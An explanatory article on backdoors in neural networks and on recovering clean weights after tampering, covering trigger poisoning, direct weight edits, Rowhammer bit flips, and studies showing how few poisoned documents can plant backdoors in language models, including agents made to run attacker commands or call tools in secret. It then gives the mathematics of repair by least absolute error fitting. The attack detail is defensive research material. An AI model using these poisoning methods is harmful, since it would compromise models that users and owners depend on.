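# Backdoors in neural networks and the recovery of clean weights from contaminated models

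## What is a backdoor, and how do backdoors and other noise get into a network?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Someone may have planted it by tampering with the training data or by altering the finished network. Either way, the backdoor is stored in the network's parameters, the thousands to billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Weight recovery is the attempt to work out what those numbers would have been without the tampering and restore them. It treats a backdoor roughly as noise added to a clean signal, and so groups backdoors with memory faults, transmission errors and rounding.

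### A network small enough to work out by hand

In a simple example, pictures have three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network has to classify each picture by whether the first or the second pixel is brighter. The third pixel is in a corner and is black in every ordinary picture.

The network has two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output and form a hidden layer. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called its bias, and passes the total through the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The first unit has weights 1, −1 and 0, the second has weights −1, 1 and 0, and both have a bias of −0.1. The output layer's weights are 1 and −1, so the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. A positive output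 means "the first pixel is brighter".

On the picture (0.8, 0.2, 0), the first unit computes 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. The second computes −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5, which gives the right answer. The bias makes both units ignore differences smaller than 0.1. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, stacking layers would achieve nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

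The weights of a real network come from training, which starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent. The training program runs an example with a known answer through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the right output for the picture above is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. For each weight of the first unit, the slope of the loss is the error (0.5 − 1 = −0.5) times the unit's output weight (1) times the pixel that the weight multiplies, so the three slopes are −0.4, −0.1 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 1.04, −0.99 and 0, and this change alone raises the output from 0.5 to 0.534. The second unit's weights don't change because ReLU sets that unit's output to 0.

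The third weight did not move, and it never will on ordinary pictures, because its slope is a multiple of the third pixel, which is always black and so has a value of zero. Training can move weights only in directions that the training inputs supply. Both backdoors and weight recovery rely on this.

Larger images call for one more idea. A convolutional network cuts the image into patches and applies the same small set of weights, a kernel or filter, to each of them, so that one kernel looks for one local pattern everywhere. Lu, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Purification Of Contaminated Convolutional Neural Networks Via Robust Recovery*, analyse the simplest version, in which the patches do not overlap. With m patches x₁, …, xₘ of k numbers each, and p kernels, the prediction is

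ŷ = Σⱼ βⱼ Σᵢ ReLU(Wⱼ · xᵢ),

where Wⱼ holds the k weights of kernel j and βⱼ is its weight in the output layer. An ordinary hidden layer (without biases) is the case of a single patch that covers the whole input.

### A patch in the corner

An attacker can tamper with the three-pixel training set by adding pictures whose corner is white and labelling them all "the second pixel is brighter", whatever the other two pixels show. Training now changes the third weights, which the original pictures left unchanged. One setting that fits both the original and the added pictures gives the second unit a third weight of 3. The output for a picture with a black corner stays exactly the same. On (0.8, 0.2, 1), however, the second unit now computes −0.8 + 0.2 + 3 − 0.1 = 2.3, the output falls to −1.8, and the network gives the wrong answer. Any picture with a white corner now gets the answer "the second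 pixel is brighter", whether or not that is true.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. They added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies a label of their choosing and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of passing one digit off as another. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly, while the network gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91% of triggered images.

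Nearly all work on backdoors reports some version of clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender removing a backdoor wants to lower the attack success rate and preserve clean accuracy. The attack success rate need not reach zero. For example, if the attacker wants triggered digits to be classified as 8, even a clean network will sometimes mistake a triggered 3 for an 8.

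Gu and colleagues moved from digits to road signs, where a backdoor could do more harm. They trained a detector to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, and the attack succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. The detector had groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and these remained after partial retraining. After a user retrained the last layers of a similar backdoored network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

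### How the parameters get changed

Poisoned training data is the best-studied route. The attacker may be the contractor who runs the training, or a stranger who never touches the model but whose web page ends up in a training set. Poisoning changes many parameters, in principle all of them, because gradient descent adjusts every active weight at every step. The final weights therefore differ from those that training without the poisoned examples would have produced, including in ways unrelated to the trigger.

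An attacker who has the finished model can add a backdoor without training it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this by editing the weights directly. They strengthened a path from the trigger to the desired output through neurons that the network hardly used on normal inputs. On four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The edits were concentrated in 3 to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer, and the attacker doesn't need the original training data. Anyone who can download a public model and redistribute it could do this.

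Bit flips can change even fewer parameters. A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and reading one row of memory repeatedly can make charge leak from neighboring rows until some bits change. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. An attacker who only shares a machine with the victim can use it on a model that is already running. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) needed to flip only one bit. On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 0.06%. One bit can be enough because computers store a weight as digits and an exponent, and a flip in the exponent, unlike a harmless one in the last digits, can change the weight by orders of magnitude.

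*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in real memory only about 0.05% of cells can be flipped, that the vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip, and that hammering also flips bits the attacker did not target. Two earlier attacks on the same small image classifier needed 84 and 12 flips at arbitrary places, which any actual chip is unlikely to allow. When Roy and colleagues planned their attack around the flips that three specific chips could produce, they reached a success rate close to 90% and kept accuracy above 83%. A real Rowhammer attack therefore alters a small number of weights, though more than the headline figure of one bit suggests, and some of the changes are accidental.

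Bits also flip without an attacker, because of radiation, ageing parts or manufacturing defects. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects reports from large training runs. Such faults disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six disruptions in 54 days. A flip in a stored model alters one weight, whereas a flip during training corrupts a gradient, which can reach every processor in a run where thousands pool their gradients. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the training of a small language model, most barely changed its measured performance, but in every run the parameters moved away from those of an otherwise identical run without faults.

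Transmission errors arise in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server. The usual cause is a poor radio link. In *Lightweight Federated Learning over Wireless Edge Networks* (2025), each device sends its update as one packet with a checksum, so the server can detect damaged packets. *Resilient Federated LQR over Noisy and Lossy Uplinks via Scalar Communication* (2026), which is about jointly tuning controllers rather than training neural networks, describes the two possible failures. A lost packet removes one participant's whole contribution, and noise on the channel alters every number in the message. Both failures change many parameters, mostly by small amounts.

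Finally, noise gets in when the model's own developer rounds the weights. Storing each weight as one of 256 levels instead of a 32-bit number makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.8137 becomes 0.81. Rounding changes nearly every parameter, but by no more than half the gap between levels, as long as the levels cover the whole range of weights. *Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks* (2025) represents both channel noise and rounding error as a vector added to the true weights, and Lu and colleagues describe poisoning and direct edits the same way.

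### How little poison is enough

In Gu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Later attacks have needed far less poisoned data, in one case a single example.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, conjecture that an attacker can backdoor any machine learning model with one poisoned example, without knowing the rest of the data. They prove this for linear regression and linear classification, models that take one weighted sum of the input and have no hidden layer. The idea is the same as in the black corner example. Suppose the honest data have no component in some direction, and the attacker adds one example of length η in that direction, with the label 1. The model's weight in that direction then depends only on this example and on regularisation,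 a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. If C is the importance of fitting the data relative to that penalty, the trained model's output on the poisoned example is Cη²/(1 + Cη²), which is 0.9 when C = 1 and η = 3. The poisoned model and the clean one behave identically on honest data.

When the honest data have some component in the chosen direction, the attack still succeeds with high probability, but the poison has to be larger, and the proof guarantees only that the damage to normal performance is limited. The attacker must also know the size of the training set and the mean and variance of the data's total extent in that direction. The proof for regression also assumes that the attacker can adjust the trigger's strength for each input during the attack, which isn't possible with a sticker on a stop sign. In many datasets, a poisoned example far larger than the others would be easy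 to spot. The theorem shows that keeping the share of poisoned data below some threshold does not protect a linear model, but this remains a conjecture for deep networks.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on large models by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a fixed keyword as the trigger, then random gibberish. The backdoor was to produce gibberish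 after the keyword. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack succeeds if it sharply raises perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 indicates visibly damaged output. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so the result hardly changed even though the share varied more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

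It would be a mistake to take 250 as a general constant. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study also left open whether such backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up both points. They poisoned the initial training text of three models, put each model through a clean version of the later stages, and tested whether the resulting agent would run a command of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the backdoor came through all the stages, and the attack success rate rose with model size: 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4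 billion. (They counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, a generous measure.)

But 0.1% of that corpus is roughly half a million documents. With a rarer trigger and only 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Fine-tuning also takes more poisoned examples when the behaviour is more demanding. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a model of 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor of the same name that makes an agent call a tool in secret. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. As in the larger study, the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

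In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data creates a backdoor. In one experiment with MNIST, they put a white corner patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7, alongside correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. This is probably because the network could först predict the label 7 from the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 alone. Once the same shapes also appeared with their correct labels, only the patch distinguished the images labelled 7.

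This conflicts less with the earlier results than it first seems to. Souly and colleagues always had plenty of clean text in the mixture, so their models probably had enough contrast from the start, and adding more clean text changed little. A defender therefore cannot rely on a bigger clean dataset to dilute a backdoor, which may come from only a few hundred documents among many millions.

### Detecting, blocking and removing

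Detection is one of three possible responses to a suspected backdoor, and its aim is to determine whether a given network contains one. Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger and look for its effects, and Hong and colleagues note that these methods depend heavily on that reconstruction. After a positive result, the owner knows not to trust the model, but the model itself is unchanged.

Blocking uses a filter to look for the trigger in each input while the model is in use, and to reject or clean suspicious inputs. The backdoor remains in the weights, so the protection lasts only as long as the filter recognises the trigger. Some triggers are also hard to filter. The natural trigger that Hu and colleagues used was an ordinary-looking file path, and removing such paths from users' requests would make the agent less useful, so they recommend checking each action before the agent runs it.

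Removal changes the network's parameters so that the trigger no longer works. The owner might fine-tune the network on clean data, or prune it by deleting neurons that seem to contribute to the backdoor. Weight recovery is a more ambitious kind of removal because it tries to compute the parameters the network would have had if nobody had interfered.

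## How can clean weights be recovered without retraining?

In *Model Repair*, Gao and Lafferty (2020) studied models that are trained on clean data and then have some of their parameters changed, whether by a backdoor or for another reason. They proved that an owner who still has the training inputs, but not the labels, can often recover the original parameters without retraining if the model has many more parameters than training examples. Under their conditions, the owner recovers those parameters exactly.

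The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, whose prediction θ · x = θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ has one parameter for each of the p numbers in the input. Repairing a neural network takes more work, but the same principle applies to its hidden layer.

### The noise model

Write θ for the clean parameters and z for the changes. The owner sees only the corrupted parameters

η = θ + z.

Each parameter is contaminated independently with probability ε. The change zⱼ is zero if the parameter is not contaminated and is drawn from a distribution Qⱼ if it is, so zⱼ ~ (1 − ε)δ₀ + εQⱼ, where δ₀ is the distribution that always gives zero. Qⱼ can be any distribution and can differ for every parameter, so the changes may be enormous or all positive. The owner doesn't know which parameters changed or how large ε is.

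The contamination model also requires the uncorrupted parameters to keep their exact values. This excludes rounding, which changes almost every parameter. The changes must also be independent of the training inputs. A bit flip caused by a cosmic ray meets this requirement, but changes made by an attacker who has seen the data may not.

### Trained parameters as an error-correcting code

Repair is possible because gradient descent can't move the parameters just anywhere. Take a training example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The parameters affect the loss on this example only through the prediction θ · xᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is therefore gᵢxᵢ, where gᵢ is a single number, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. One step of gradient descent with step size γ replaces θ by

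θ − (γ/n)(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + gₙxₙ).

Suppose training starts from θ = 0. After one step θ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The next step subtracts another weighted sum of the same inputs, which leaves a weighted sum again, and so on for as long as training lasts. Whenever it stops,

θ = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

for some numbers u₁, …, uₙ. In other words, θ lies in the span of the training inputs. This is why the corner weight of the three-pixel network stayed at zero.

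The argument works for any loss that depends on θ only through the prediction, so it covers logistic regression as well as least squares. It also covers training on random batches, where the sum includes only the examples in those batches. If training starts from nonzero values, the *change* from those values lies in the span. The owner then also needs the starting values, or a stored random seed that regenerates them.

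The training inputs form the columns of a design matrix A with p rows and n columns, so that θ = Au. For a model with 10,000 parameters trained on 50 examples, the 50 entries of u determine all 10,000 parameters for a given A.

Gao and Lafferty compare this to an error-correcting code, in which a sender adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. Here the message is the list of n labels. Training encodes the labels as p parameters, noise corrupts some of these, and repair recovers the original parameters. A linear model with more parameters than examples can normally fit its labels exactly, and then y = Aᵀθ = AᵀAu. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others, the labels determine u and u determines the labels. The owner does not need the labels for the repair because the parameters already contain them in a highly redundant form, and a successful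 repair also recovers the labels.

The training inputs determine this code, so the owner of a trained model can't choose it. An engineer who could choose a code for this kind of noise would repeat each number many times, since the untouched copies would agree exactly. Gao and Lafferty note that if the training inputs are lost, a new unlabelled dataset can replace them, provided that its span contains the span of the old one. The new dataset needs at least as many inputs as the old one has independent directions and will usually have more, which means more unknown numbers to find from the same p parameters.

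The model has to be overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters (p) than training inputs (n). If p ≤ n, the inputs typically span the whole space, so training could produce any list of p numbers, and the corrupted parameters look as legitimate as the clean ones. When p > n, training cannot produce most lists of p numbers, and a random change to the clean parameters almost always gives one of these impossible lists.

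Each untouched parameter supplies one correct equation for the n unknowns in u. Any method needs at least n such equations to determine u, and one more to confirm the solution. For randomly drawn inputs, n + 1 untouched parameters would in principle be enough, because a wrong u would almost never fit that many parameters. But the owner doesn't know which parameters are untouched, and trying every combination would take far too long for all but tiny models.

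Recovery requires both many parameters and a training method that spreads the information over them. Gao and Lafferty illustrate this with a design in which all p features are identical. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and label 5. Gradient descent from zero ends at θ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), while a sparse method, which uses as few nonzero parameters as possible, might choose (5, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both fit the label perfectly. If noise then changes the first parameter to 7, the gradient descent solution becomes (7, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the 7 is easy to identify as the corrupted value. The sparse solution becomes (7, 0, 0, 0, 0), from which the 5 can't be recovered because the other four parameters would be zero whatever the label was.

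### The least absolute error fit

To decode, Gao and Lafferty look for the coefficients that bring Au as close as possible to the corrupted parameters, measuring closeness by the sum of absolute errors:

û = the u that minimises |η₁ − a₁ · u| + … + |ηₚ − aₚ · u|.

Here aⱼ is row j of the design matrix, which lists the values of feature j in the n training examples. The repaired parameters are Aû. This reverses the roles in the usual regression problem, since the p parameters serve as data points and the n training examples serve as the unknowns.

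The method is older than least squares, and *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2018) traces it to Boscovich and Laplace in the 18th century. A computer can carry it out as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities. The program introduces a number tⱼ for each parameter, requires −tⱼ ≤ ηⱼ − aⱼ · u ≤ tⱼ, and minimises t₁ + … + tₚ.

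With a single training input, the calculation can be done by hand. Let x = (1, 2, −1, 1, −2), and suppose training changed the parameters by 0.5x = (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0.5, −1). The repair has to find the coefficient 0.5 from a corrupted version of this change. The table shows two corrupted versions, each with two of the five entries wrong.

| Entry | x | Clean change | Scattered noise | Divided by x | Coordinated noise | Divided by x |
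|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 | **4** | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | **−1.5** | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | **−4** | 2 |

Each ratio ηⱼ/xⱼ is a separate estimate of the coefficient. The absolute error |ηⱼ − xⱼu| equals |xⱼ| times the distance between u and that estimate, so the fit minimises the sum of these distances weighted by |xⱼ|. The minimum is at the weighted median of the estimates, where the total weights below and above balance.

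With the scattered noise, the estimates in increasing order are −1.5 (weight 1), 0.5 (weight 1 + 1 + 2 = 4) and 2 (weight 2). The weights add up to 7, so the median is where the running total passes 3.5. That happens at 0.5, the correct coefficient, so multiplying x by 0.5 restores all five entries. The size of the errors in the two bad entries doesn't matter, as long as each one's estimate stays on its side of 0.5.

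Least squares lacks this protection. It divides the sum of the products xⱼηⱼ (9.5) by the sum of the squares xⱼ² (11) and returns about 0.86. The repaired change is wrong in all five entries, including the three that the noise had not affected.

### When the noise is coordinated

In the last two columns, the fit returns the wrong coefficient. Entries 2 and 5 have become 4 and −4, and both now give the estimate 2. Their combined weight is 4, against 3 for the three clean entries, so the weighted median is 2. The fit fails because both bad estimates are above the true value, not just because the noise hit the two heaviest entries. If entry 5 had become 2 instead of −4, its estimate would be −1, the bad estimates would lie on opposite sides of the true value, and the fit would still return 0.5.

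Karmalkar and Price use an inequality that covers the worst case. Moving the coefficients away from the truth by a vector Δ raises the error on each clean entry by |aⱼ · Δ| and lowers the error on each corrupted entry by at most |aⱼ · Δ|. The fit therefore recovers the true coefficients if, for every direction Δ, the sum of |aⱼ · Δ| over the clean entries is larger than the sum over the corrupted ones. The clean and corrupted sums are 4 and 3 in the scattered example, and 3 and 4 in the coordinated one. When the inequality fails, the fit may still succeed, depending on the noise, as the case with opposite errors shows.

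Karmalkar and Price found that if the training inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, the fit withstands changes to up to about 23.9% of the entries, even when someone chooses the changes after seeing the inputs, given enough entries per unknown. The worst choice is to corrupt the entries where |aⱼ · Δ| is largest, and the 23.9% of normally distributed values with the largest magnitudes make up half of the total magnitude. Above that share, some patterns of changes make the fit fail.

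A different decoder might do better. In the coordinated example, choosing the value that most entries agree on would have given the right answer, since three entries give 0.5 and only two give 2. But with many unknowns, finding the coefficients that agree with the most entries is computationally intractable in general. Karmalkar and Price left open whether any fast algorithm can handle every share below a half.

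No algorithm can guarantee recovery once half the entries may be corrupted. Candes and Tao (2004) show why in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. If a list takes half its entries from the encoding of one message and half from the encoding of another, it is equally far from both, so no one can tell which message was sent. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, made the limit precise for normally distributed designs. In the notation used here, once an adversary can change more than (p − n)/2 of the p entries, no weighted sum of the coefficients is guaranteed to be recoverable.

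In 2004, before Gao and Lafferty's work, Candes and Tao used this fit to decode messages made of real numbers, but their guarantees were weak. Their proof covered errors in about 0.036% of the entries when the code was four times as long as the message, and about 0.023% when it was twice as long. In experiments with the same two ratios, the fit recovered the message every time with up to about 34% and 17% of the entries corrupted, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the proof had to cover every possible pattern of errors, while the experiments used random ones. Candes and Tao also thought their bounds were far too pessimistic.

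Gao and Lafferty noticed that trained parameters are already a code of this kind, and proved how much noise the decoder can handle when the noise is independent of the inputs. Under that assumption, the limits of 23.9% and one half no longer apply.

### The recovery theorem

The theorem puts two conditions on the design matrix. The first concerns balance (Gao and Lafferty call it Condition A). For any fixed numbers c₁, …, cₚ between −1 and 1, the average of the rows weighted by these numbers must be short:

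‖(1/p)(c₁a₁ + … + cₚaₚ)‖² ≤ σ²n/p

with high probability, for some σ that doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. Uncorrelated rows with entries of mean zero and variance at most 1 satisfy this. Each of the n coordinates of the average then has a variance of at most 1/p, which gives n/p in total.

Condition B requires that, for every direction Δ of length 1, the average of |aⱼ · Δ| over the p rows is at least some λ > 0 and the average of its square is at most some Λ². Any change in the coefficients therefore alters a good share of the parameters. This rules out designs in which a few parameters carry most of the information, the problem that made the sparse model (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) impossible to repair. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, showed that some condition of this sort is necessary, because without it the corrupted data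 may not contain the answer.

Theorem 3.1 of *Model Repair* then reads as follows. If both conditions hold and the ratio

[Λ√((n/p) log(ep/n)) + εσ√(n/p)] / [λ(1 − ε)]

is sufficiently small, the least absolute error fit returns the true coefficients exactly, with high probability. (The e inside the logarithm is the constant 2.718….)

For normally distributed inputs, σ, λ and Λ are constants, so apart from the logarithm, p must be large compared with n/(1 − ε)². (One sentence in the paper mistakenly has n(1 − ε)², but the corollary just above it gives the right form.) The number of parameters needed per training example is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − ε)², which is 4 when half the parameters are corrupted, 100 when 90% are, and 10,000 when 99% are. The theorem doesn't define "sufficiently small", so the owner of a particular model can't use it to determine whether repair will work.

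The proof compares the fit's total error at a candidate u with its total error at the true coefficients u\*.

Let D(u) be this difference divided by p. D is zero at u\*, and it is zero or less at û because the fit minimizes the total error. Suppose û were at a distance t or more from u\*. Because D is convex (bowl-shaped), it would also be zero or less at some point exactly t away from u\*. The proof shows that D is positive at every such point, so û must be less than t away from u\*.

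Each untouched parameter fits perfectly at u\* and worse anywhere else, so these parameters raise D, and by the spread condition they raise it by at least λ(1 − ε)t in expectation. The corrupted parameters can lower D. Near u\*, each one pulls along its row aⱼ with a strength between −1 and 1 that depends only on how often its noise is positive or negative. By the balance condition, these pulls largely cancel, and together they lower D by at most εσ√(n/p)t. The actual noise also differs from its average, but a probability bound limits this effect to a constant times Λ√((n/p) log(ep/n))t for all points at distance t at once.

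All three amounts are proportional to t, so t drops out of the comparison. If the untouched parameters outweigh the rest at one distance, they do so at every distance, however small, so û must equal u\* and the recovery is exact.

The proof also shows why ε may approach 1. The influence of the untouched parameters shrinks in proportion to 1 − ε, but the combined influence of the corrupted ones shrinks with √(n/p) as the model grows, because thousands of effects in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. With 50 examples and 10,000 parameters, √(n/p) is about 0.07. Any untouched share, however small, therefore outweighs the corrupted parameters if the model is large enough.

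This depends on having a correct copy of the training inputs. In the classical setting of robust statistics, which goes back to Peter Huber in the 1960s, a bad data point may be wrong in its inputs as well as its response. Recovery is possible in that setting only if the share of bad points is below some small constant. In the worked example, each entry has weight |xⱼ|, so changing the recorded x₂ from 2 to 100 would give that entry more than half of the total weight, enough to determine the answer alone.

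The noise needn't be symmetric, even though a median normally moves when all the errors are positive. A positive error pulls the coefficient up where xⱼ is positive and down where xⱼ is negative, so if the inputs are centred on zero, even one-sided errors don't pull it consistently in either direction. Gao and Lafferty also prove a version of the theorem (Theorem 3.2) that replaces the balance condition with a symmetry condition, which requires that flipping the signs of randomly chosen rows leave the distribution of the design matrix unchanged.

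### How the theorem compares with related results

Wright and Ma (2008) had already proved, in *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, that recovery from almost total corruption is possible for a different kind of design. They had noticed that a face recognition program identified people almost perfectly with up to 60% of the pixels randomly corrupted. They treated a new photograph as a weighted sum of stored ones plus an error, and minimised the sum of the absolute values of the weights and errors. As the number of pixels grows, this can correct any fixed share of errors below 100%, for almost all patterns of errors. However, the stored photographs must be very similar to one another, and the weights must be non-negative and mostly zero.

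Wright and Ma's result and the repair theorem share a limitation. When nearly all entries are corrupted, the few clean ones must still outnumber the unknowns, so there must be far fewer unknowns than entries. Wright and Ma therefore require the number of nonzero weights to grow more slowly than the number of pixels. In model repair, the number of training examples must become a vanishing fraction of the number of parameters.

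d'Orsi and colleagues later came close to settling how many parameters are needed. They studied the Huber loss, which squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones, under noise that is fixed before anyone draws the inputs. In the notation used here, p need only be a large enough multiple of n/(1 − ε)², without the logarithm, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their setting is slightly different, because the "good" entries may still contain small errors. What they guarantee is accordingly a small error in the coefficients, where Gao and Lafferty guarantee none.

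They also found a faster method, similar to the hand calculation above, for normally distributed inputs. For each unknown coefficient, it divides every entry by the matching input value and takes the ordinary median of the results. It then subtracts what these estimates explain and repeats this on fresh entries. The running time is proportional to the size of the design matrix, which would matter for a model with millions of parameters.

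### Simulations with linear models

Gao and Lafferty tested the fit on simulated linear models with n = 50 training examples. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computed the smallest parameter vector that fits the labels, which, like the result of gradient descent, lies in the span of the inputs. They then corrupted each parameter with probability ε by adding noise with mean 1 and variance 1, so most changes were upward. The number of parameters per example was 200/j², for j from 1 to 6. For each setting, they ran 500 trials and counted how often the repair restored every parameter exactly.

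These sizes make √(n/p) rise in equal steps as j increases. If the theorem has the right form, the share of corruption the fit can handle should fall in equal steps. It did, with the success rate dropping from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around ε = 1 − 0.085j.

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, provide a way to check this against an exact prediction. They proved that problems of this type, with normally distributed data, switch abruptly from almost certain success to almost certain failure, and they derived a formula for the location of the switch. Candes and Tao had shown that the least absolute error fit is equivalent to finding the sparse vector z from p − n measurements of it. Combining the two results puts the switch where

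1 − n/p = ψ(ε), with ψ(ε) = min over τ ≥ 0 of ε(1 + τ²) + (1 − ε)E[max(|g| − τ, 0)²].

Here g is a random number from the standard normal distribution and E denotes the average. The formula includes the share of corrupted parameters but not the size of the noise.

| j | Parameters per example | Parameters (p) | Corrupted share at the switch, simulated | Corrupted share at the switch, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
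| 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 92% | 91% |
| 2 | 50 | 2,500 | 83% | 82% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 1,111 | 75% | 74% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 625 | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 8 | 400 | 58% | 57% |
| 6 | 5.6 | 278 | 49% | 48% |

The simulated column follows from the constant 0.085, and the two columns differ by about one percentage point throughout. When ε is close to 1, the formula simplifies to p ≈ (π/2)n/(1 − ε)², or about 1.6/(1 − ε)² parameters per example. This gives the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, at least for normally distributed inputs, and suggests that the logarithm comes from the method of proof.

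The least absolute error fit is fast, but it needs more untouched parameters than may be strictly necessary. In the largest model, it needs roughly 900 out of 10,000, while by the counting argument 51 could be enough for a decoder with unlimited time.

In another experiment, Gao and Lafferty fixed p at 500 and n at 50 and gave the inputs a positive mean μ, which they raised from 0 to 2/√n, or about 0.28. The share of corruption that the fit could handle fell as the mean rose, then seemed to level off. The theorem suggests a decline, because the bound in the balance condition grows from n/p to n/p + μ²n. In the extreme case, where the input is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the fit is the median of the parameters, and upward noise in more than half of them makes it fail. Pixel brightness is never negative, so an image model would be easier to repair if its owner had subtracted the average brightness from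 the pictures before training.

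## When is exact recovery proved for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network?

Gao and Lafferty proved that their method can restore every weight of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network must be very wide, the input dimension must be much larger than the number of training examples, and the noise must corrupt only a small share of the weights. The developer must also have finished training with an unusual step, freezing the hidden layer and retraining the output layer from zero. After ordinary training, the proof guarantees exact recovery of the hidden layer but only approximate recovery of the output layer.

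### The network and its training

The network has p hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√p)[β₁ψ(W₁ · x) + … + βₚψ(Wₚ · x)].

Here Wⱼ holds the d weights of hidden unit j, and βⱼ is that unit's weight in the output layer. The activation function ψ is either ReLU or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The network has no biases. The factor 1/√p keeps the output at a moderate size in wide networks, since p terms of size 1 with random signs add up to about √p in size.

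Training starts from random weights W(0) and β(0). Each number in Wⱼ(0) comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so Wⱼ(0) has a length of about 1. Each βⱼ(0) comes from the standard normal distribution. Every step of gradient descent updates the output weights and then the hidden weights:

βⱼ ← βⱼ − (γ/√p) Σᵢ rᵢ ψ(Wⱼ · xᵢ)

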